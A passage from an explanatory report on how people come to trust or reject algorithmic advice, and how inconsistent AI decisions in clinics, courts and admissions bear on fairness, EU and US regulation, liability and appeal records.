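If everyone had to use the fixed model, the average error would be about 18.2, lower than in either case. Letting people make limited adjustments is therefore most useful where they are free to ignore the model. It also suits percentiles and probabilities better than yes-or-no decisions, where any change reverses the answer.

### When people prefer algorithms

Other experiments seem to show the opposite of algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, and let them revise their guesses. The advice was one pound off. People moved 45% of the way toward it when they thought it came from an algorithm, but only 30% when they thought it came from other people. They showed the same preference when predicting song rankings and romantic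 attraction.

In another experiment, Logg and colleagues used the airline task from the 2015 studies. Before making any forecast, 88% of participants preferred to base their pay on the algorithm's estimate rather than another person's, and 66% preferred it to their own.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the participants had not yet seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the 2015 studies, people who had seen no forecasts also had more confidence in the model than in the human. Staff may therefore start with plenty of trust in a new system and lose it in the first weeks, when they first see its errors.

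Attitudes also depend on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies described in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), found that people prefer AI only when they consider it more capable than humans and think the task doesn't require attention to someone's individual circumstances. They tend to accept AI for detecting fraud but resist it for medical diagnosis, where they want to be treated as individuals. A second meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), covers 76,142 people and found that consumers are slightly averse to AI on average, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, though this varies strongly with context.

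### Expertise, stakes and who decides

Experts may reject good advice before they see any errors. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied people making a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. The advice was always sound, and participants never learned whether their decisions were right. Yet those who considered themselves financial experts accepted less of the advice over time. The researchers attribute this to the repeated effort of comparing the AI's advice with their own judgment. If they are right, when staff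 use a model less, that is weak evidence that they have found errors in it.

When the AI withheld advice on some decisions, people who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they did receive, while people who felt less expert tended to accept less. The AI withheld advice at random, so better advice can't explain the difference. Under case-by-case review, a system might withhold its answer on flagged cases. Experienced staff may welcome this, but new staff may need to know why the answer is missing and who can help them decide.

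People are also more willing to use an algorithm that advises than one that decides. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, had participants compete on price. More of them used a pricing algorithm when they could override its recommendations than when they had to hand over every decision. Use fell in both groups as participants gained experience. This decline may have been good strategy rather than aversion, because a player could win all the customers in a round by undercutting a rival's algorithm.

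The effect of high stakes is less certain. Bohlen and colleagues cite research suggesting that ethical concerns make people more averse to automated advice on high-risk decisions. But Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, warn that paid participants may respond mainly to the money, whatever stakes the task describes. An experiment in which a bad forecast loses someone a dollar is therefore a poor test of how people react when an error could send a sick patient home.

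### Contradictions and strange errors

There is little evidence on whether contradictory answers reduce trust more than ordinary errors do. None of the experiments described here compared the two directly. The closest result is from the study of ChatGPT's explanations in the previous section, in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. But that study measured whether people believed each answer, not whether they would use the system again.

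Seeing a model contradict itself may lead people to abandon it, because they expect models to be consistent. When Logg and colleagues asked people what an algorithm is, one replied that it "should be able to yield the same result for the same input". Participants in the 2015 studies rated the model as better than people at weighing information consistently.

Contradictions are also easier to notice than consistent errors, so if people lose trust mainly because of errors they notice, they may prefer a less accurate model that never contradicts itself.

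Evidence on errors that no human would make is mixed. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when on hard ones. That difference could be due to chance, but the margin of error is also consistent with an effect about as large as that of two extra errors.

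In contrast, *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports that strange answers reduced trust in a chatbot that gave parenting advice. Among equally uninformative answers, those less like what a person would expect reduced trust more and made people less likely to keep using the chatbot.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate strange errors if they can easily learn when to expect them. The errors in their experiment followed a simple pattern. A model that changes its answer because of one hedging word is much harder to predict, so its errors might reduce trust more, but this needs testing.

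### Telling sound doubt from aversion

Suppose a clinic tests a model on 2,000 past patients, describing each patient to it in two equivalent ways. The model gives conflicting answers for 120 patients and is wrong both times for another 40. That makes 200 wrong answers (120 + 2 × 40) out of 4,000, or 5%. The clinic's staff, tested on the same patients, are wrong 10% of the time.

After launch, a nurse rewords a patient's note and the model gives the opposite answer. She is right to doubt both answers, because one of them must be wrong, and a person should examine the case. But she has learned almost nothing about the model's accuracy on other patients. Adding the two answers to the test results gives 201 wrong answers out of 4,002, raising the error rate from 5.00% to 5.02%. If the clinic stopped using the model because of this contradiction, errors would roughly double.

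The same contradiction would matter much more if the clinic had tested the model on only 20 cases. If the model had got one of those wrong, the contradiction would bring its record to two wrong answers out of 22, or 9.1%. That is close to the staff's error rate, and with so few cases the clinic couldn't tell whether the model or the staff was more accurate.

Staff also need to count the times when rewording changes nothing. If they reword 50 notes and find three contradictions, the rate is 6%, the same as in the clinic's test. Someone who remembers only the three contradictions may conclude that the model is getting worse.

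A contradiction can also matter when it occurs in a type of case that the test hardly covered. Suppose the clinic tested few notes written by patients' relatives, and the model contradicts itself on 12 of 40 such notes, or 30%. At least 15% of its answers to these notes are then wrong, compared with the staff's overall error rate of 10%. With only 40 notes, the true minimum could be from about 9% to 23%, and staff may find these notes harder too. The clinic should let staff decide these cases while it measures the model's and the staff's error rates on them, and keep using the model for the rest.

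### What to tell users before launch

Users should learn the error rates of both the model and the people it would replace. If they see only the model's error rate, they may compare it with perfection. In the 2018 airline study, participants learned that the model was off by 4.3 ranks on average, but not how far off people usually were. Only 47% chose to use a model they couldn't adjust. When Logg and colleagues offered a similar choice without mentioning the model's average error, 66% chose the algorithm. This comparison is weak evidence, because the studies also differed in other ways, including the number of forecasts. Hiding the error rate would still be a poor solution, because users will soon see errors for themselves.

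Stating both rates may not be enough either, since many participants in the 2015 studies rejected the model after watching it win. But they saw the results one forecast at a time, and a clear total might be easier to act on. Users should also see examples of known contradictions, so that the first one they meet isn't a surprise, and learn what the institution does about them. The clinic in the example could write:

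> We tested the model on 2,000 of our own patients. It was wrong 5% of the time and our staff 10%. For about 6 patients in 100, it changed its answer when we reworded the note. For example, adding "a little" before "short of breath" changed "emergency" to "appointment". The 5% includes these errors. The system now checks two wordings of every note and sends the case to a nurse if the answers differ. It will still miss some errors. If you find a contradiction, please send us both wordings and ask a nurse to decide the case. We tested few notes written by relatives, so staff will decide those for now. We will publish new error rates every three months and whenever the model changes.

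## Equal treatment, legal duties and liability

Even a very accurate system can treat someone unfairly. Suppose Ada and Ben have the same symptoms, age and medical history, but Ben begins his message with "Sorry to bother you". The system gives Ada an appointment today and tells Ben to wait. Ben can complain that the decision is wrong and that it was made for a reason unrelated to his health. The system's low error rate isn't relevant to the second complaint.

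The main EU and US rules don't limit how often a system may make inconsistent decisions, so institutions have to decide how much weight to give Ben's second complaint. They also need records that would let him prove it.

### Equal treatment against accuracy

The principle that similar cases should be treated alike is much older than AI. It applies equally whether Ada and Ben get different answers because the model chose its words at random or because the clinic installed one of two equally accurate models.

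Suppose a clinic sees 100 pairs of patients, each pair as alike as Ada and Ben. Model A from the earlier example treats the two patients differently in 10 of the pairs, so 10 people get a wrong answer. The clinician who never contradicts herself treats both patients alike in every pair, but she is wrong about 20 pairs, or 40 people. If the clinic chose her to ensure equal treatment, 30 more people would get wrong answers, and those errors would not help the 10 people the model got wrong. Philosophers call this the leveling-down objection to equality. Unequal treatment is therefore a good reason to repair a diagnostic model, but not to replace it with someone less accurate.

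Ben's complaint is much stronger if people like him are usually the ones who lose. Suppose 800 of a clinic's 1,000 patients are native speakers, and the model gives contradictory decisions for 2% of the native speakers and 12% of the others. The overall rate is only 4%, but non-native speakers face six times the risk that native speakers do. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites several studies in which predictive multiplicity affected some demographic groups more than others, and examines the problem under Canadian anti-discrimination law. It also cites work in which withholding highly uncertain predictions made outcomes noticeably fairer, which supports sending such cases to people.

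Testing for equal error rates does not reveal this kind of arbitrariness. If two models are each wrong about 10% of men and 10% of women, but never about the same person, both pass the test but disagree about 20% of people. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) shows that a fairness requirement can increase multiplicity by leaving a developer with more equally good models to choose from. An institution should therefore measure both error rates and flip rates for each group.

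### When equally good models disagree

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) compares the choice between equally good models to a coin flip by the developer. Someone who fails because of that choice has reason to ask why the institution used that model.

*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) applies this to loans. US credit law requires lenders to justify a refusal, which is harder if an equally accurate model would have approved the applicant. The bank can reply that it has to use some model, and that any model will refuse people another would approve. If it approved everyone that at least one good model approved, it would lend to many people who couldn't repay. The argument therefore supports combining several models better than it supports giving each applicant the most favorable one. Members of the public surveyed for the paper strongly opposed both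 using a single model and choosing outcomes at random.

Lockfisch and colleagues similarly argue that patients can't meaningfully consent to a decision whose rationale varies unpredictably between equally valid models. But patients seldom choose which doctor is on duty, and we don't usually think this invalidates their consent. A clinic can at least tell patients when equally good models disagree about their case, whereas it can't easily find out whether doctors who never saw them would have disagreed.

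The existence of many equally good models doesn't show that most decisions are arbitrary. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that what matters is how far the models' predictions overlap, and concludes that the problem may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests. One measure is self-consistency, the chance that two models drawn at random from the equally good ones agree about a person. If a share q of the models call someone high-risk, it is

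q² + (1 − q)²

Self-consistency is 96% for a defendant whom 98% of the models classify as low-risk, and 50% for one on whom the models split evenly. Only the second defendant can fairly say that the decision was a coin toss.

Arbitrary refusals also matter more when people have no alternative. *Systemizing Multiplicity* notes that job seekers usually apply to several companies, so one arbitrary rejection may do little harm. Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, all five wrongly reject about one applicant in 100,000, but if they all use the same model, they all wrongly reject the same one in ten. Consistency within an institution is desirable, but identical mistakes across an industry can exclude someone from it entirely. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that this exclusion,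 rather than arbitrariness as such, is the main moral problem.

### The reply that people are arbitrary too

Defenders of AI reply that human decisions are also arbitrary, and there is good evidence for this, such as the bail judges who released fewer people after hearing about an unrelated defendant's arrest. Without the model, one nurse might have told Ben to wait while another saw Ada right away, so removing it would not guarantee them equal treatment.

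The reply doesn't excuse an institution that doesn't fix a model's inconsistency. A clinic can test a model on thousands of reworded messages and often improve it cheaply, which it can't do with its nurses. Ben can also ask a second nurse, but a second clinic that uses the same model may repeat the first clinic's mistake.

The reply is also weaker where the model is not clearly more accurate than people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six tools that predict defendants' behavior before trial. The tools had AUROC scores of 64% to 73%, where a useless signal scores 50%. Before a court accepts arbitrary decisions for the sake of accuracy, it should check that the tool is more accurate than people.

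Human discretion can also make treatment more or less equal, so an institution cannot assume either effect. Lee and colleagues cite a study of child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward for investigation, and workers' decisions narrowed it to 9%. They also cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode a recommended default to set harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

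### Decisions that weigh competing aims

A patient either has sepsis or doesn't, so Ada and Ben will get the same diagnosis if the model is right about both. Some decisions, such as university admissions, have no such right answer. Lee and colleagues describe admissions officers as building a class that has to satisfy several, often competing, goals. Two officers can make different choices without either being mistaken. Nobody can apply the expected-loss rule without knowing what counts as an error, so a university can't excuse arbitrary treatment with a lower error rate.

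If more applicants have equal claims than there are places, the university has to turn some of them away. John Broome argued in *Fairness* (1990) that a lottery can be fair in such cases because it gives people with equal claims an equal chance. Letting an accident of wording or training decide is not a fair lottery, since some applicants may have had no chance at all. A university could instead draw lots openly among the applicants it can't separate, although the survey on multiplicity suggests many people would dislike this.

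A bail decision combines a factual question, whether a defendant will return to court, with a value judgment about how much risk justifies jail. Lee and colleagues cite a Virginia study in which judges were lenient toward young defendants despite their high risk scores. The judges may have accepted the predictions but thought that young people deserved another chance, in which case they weren't correcting the model.

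Suppose a court jails defendants whose risk of missing a hearing is above 25%, and a model estimates one defendant's risk at 22% under one wording and 26% under another. If the court averages the two estimates, as it does for everyone, the defendant's risk is 24% and the court releases them. Averaging reduces the influence of wording on who falls above the threshold, but it doesn't settle whether 25% is the right threshold.

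### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems that it classifies as high-risk, which include many of those used in medicine, courts and admissions. The European Commission publishes the current text article by article. *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
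- remain aware of automation bias, which the article names
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely

The article requires that people be able to override the system, but not that they review every decision. It calls for oversight proportionate to the risk, which doesn't rule out case-by-case review. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

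Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether making people aware of automation bias is enough, since system design and working conditions also cause it. The experiments on reviewers support this doubt, because doctors accepted wrong answers even after a course on evaluating AI.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include admissions, credit scoring and emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply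 by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The Act comes closest to a consistency standard in *Article 15*. High-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. But the article sets no maximum flip rate and doesn't require developers to test equivalent inputs. Developers must declare a system's accuracy, but they could declare 95% for both models A and B from the earlier example, despite the models' different flip rates. The article also requires the Commission to encourage better benchmarks, so a consistency test could become standard practice.

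### Decisions based solely on automated processing

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. To use health data in such decisions, the institution needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so institutions should check the text in force.

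In a clinic that uses case-by-case review, a person decides the flagged cases, but the unflagged ones may still be solely automated decisions under this law. Letting staff override the model doesn't necessarily change that, because EU regulators expect the person to have the authority and competence to change the result, and to consider it properly. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

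In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EU's data-protection supervisor (EDPS) warns that human oversight can lead institutions and affected people to assume, without good reason, that the system will always work reliably. A reviewer who accepts nearly all of the system's decisions may therefore provide neither real protection nor a legal defense.

The GDPR sets no standard for consistency, but its rules on explanation can expose inconsistency. In a 2025 case about a refused phone contract, the Court of Justice suggested that a company might explain an automated decision by saying how different personal data would have changed the result. If Ben learned that removing "Sorry to bother you" would have got him an appointment, he would have strong grounds for an appeal.

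Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a decision that relies on an AI system significantly affects someone, even if a person made the final decision. The right covers most systems listed in Annex III. The institution must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not this article, so people may be unable to use the right before December 2027. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, expects the right to have limited practical effect because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

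### Which medical software the FDA regulates

In the US, a hospital first needs to know whether its software counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains this in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on January 29. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings.
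2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A program that reads X-rays is therefore a device, and so is one that advises patients directly. The FDA also regards software for urgent decisions as a device because staff are unlikely to have time to check its reasoning, and it notes that time pressure makes automation bias worse. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may be exempt, but one that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours is not.

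The FDA used to be stricter about software that gives only one recommendation. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics had argued that some conditions in the previous version, from 2022, went beyond the law.

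None of the four criteria concerns consistency. The guidance recommends telling professionals about groups of patients for whom a system's performance is untested or highly variable, but it doesn't recommend telling them how often the system's answers change with the wording of the input. If the software is exempt, the FDA may not have reviewed it, so the hospital's own tests matter even more.

More specific rules for language models may follow. The FDA has published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and took comments until October 19, 2026. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* describes a proposal to match requirements to a device's autonomy and clinical importance. The FDA's paper is neither policy nor draft guidance, so it imposes no duties yet.

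### Liability for following or overriding the model

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused harm. Using AI does not change that test, so a doctor can be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for overriding a correct one. Experiments suggest that jurors may judge doctors more harshly for overriding a correct recommendation.

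In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to imagine being jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
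| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Study participants were 13 to 17 percentage points more likely to side with the patient when a radiologist had overridden a correct AI than when the radiologist had no AI. Agreeing with a wrong AI neither protected radiologists significantly nor counted against them. When participants learned how often the AI's alerts were false, the share who sided with the patient in the brain bleed case fell from 72.9% to about half. An institution that measures and records its model's error rate may therefore also protect its staff from liability.

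In an earlier experiment on treatment decisions, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants considered the physician more reasonable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice in favor of standard care did not similarly protect the physician.

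These participants read short descriptions online, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case with one another. The radiology experiment also covered only missed illnesses, not patients harmed by needless treatment. Still, doctors who expect jurors to react this way have a reason to accept alerts they think are false.

A model that contradicts itself could put reviewers in a particularly difficult position. Suppose it recommends the emergency department on one run and an appointment on another. Whichever answer the reviewer chooses, if it turns out to be wrong, the record will show that the model also gave the right one. No experiment described here tested how jurors would react to this. The institution can reduce the risk to staff by stating in its policy that a person must decide such cases, and by recording both answers and the reviewer's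 reason.

The developer may also be liable. A new EU directive on defective products covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Injured people have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. An institution that substantially modifies a system may count as its manufacturer, so a hospital should get legal advice before retraining a model to make it more consistent.

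### What to record for an appeal

To contest a decision, people need to know that AI was involved. *Article 26* of the AI Act will require institutions to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. *Article 12* will require these systems to be able to record events automatically. Six months is too short for many disputes. In England, for example, a patient usually has three years to sue for negligence. Institutions should keep the logs for as long as someone could bring a claim, subject to privacy law.

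| Record | How it helps someone contest the decision |
|---|---|
| The exact input, including any automatic summary | Shows missing or wrong facts, and allows a test with different wording |
| Model version, settings and decision threshold | Lets the institution repeat the decision under the same conditions |
| Every answer, and the result of each consistency check | Shows whether the system contradicted itself about this person |
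| The reviewer's name, and their judgment before and after seeing the answer | Shows whether someone with authority really considered the case |
| The reason for the final decision | Gives the person a specific claim to dispute |

The institution has to save the model's answers, because the supplier may withdraw the model and even the same version may produce a different answer next time. Anyone who contests a decision should get the record in plain language, with other people's private details removed.

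If Ben appeals, the clinic can run his message through the system several times with and without the apology. If the apology changes the answer, a nurse who hasn't seen the first decision should decide his case. If it doesn't, the system may still have misjudged him, so a nurse should check the facts.

When an appeal succeeds because something irrelevant in the input affected the decision, the institution should search its records for other people affected in the same way. Most of them will not have appealed, since they could not have known that someone like Ada got a different answer.
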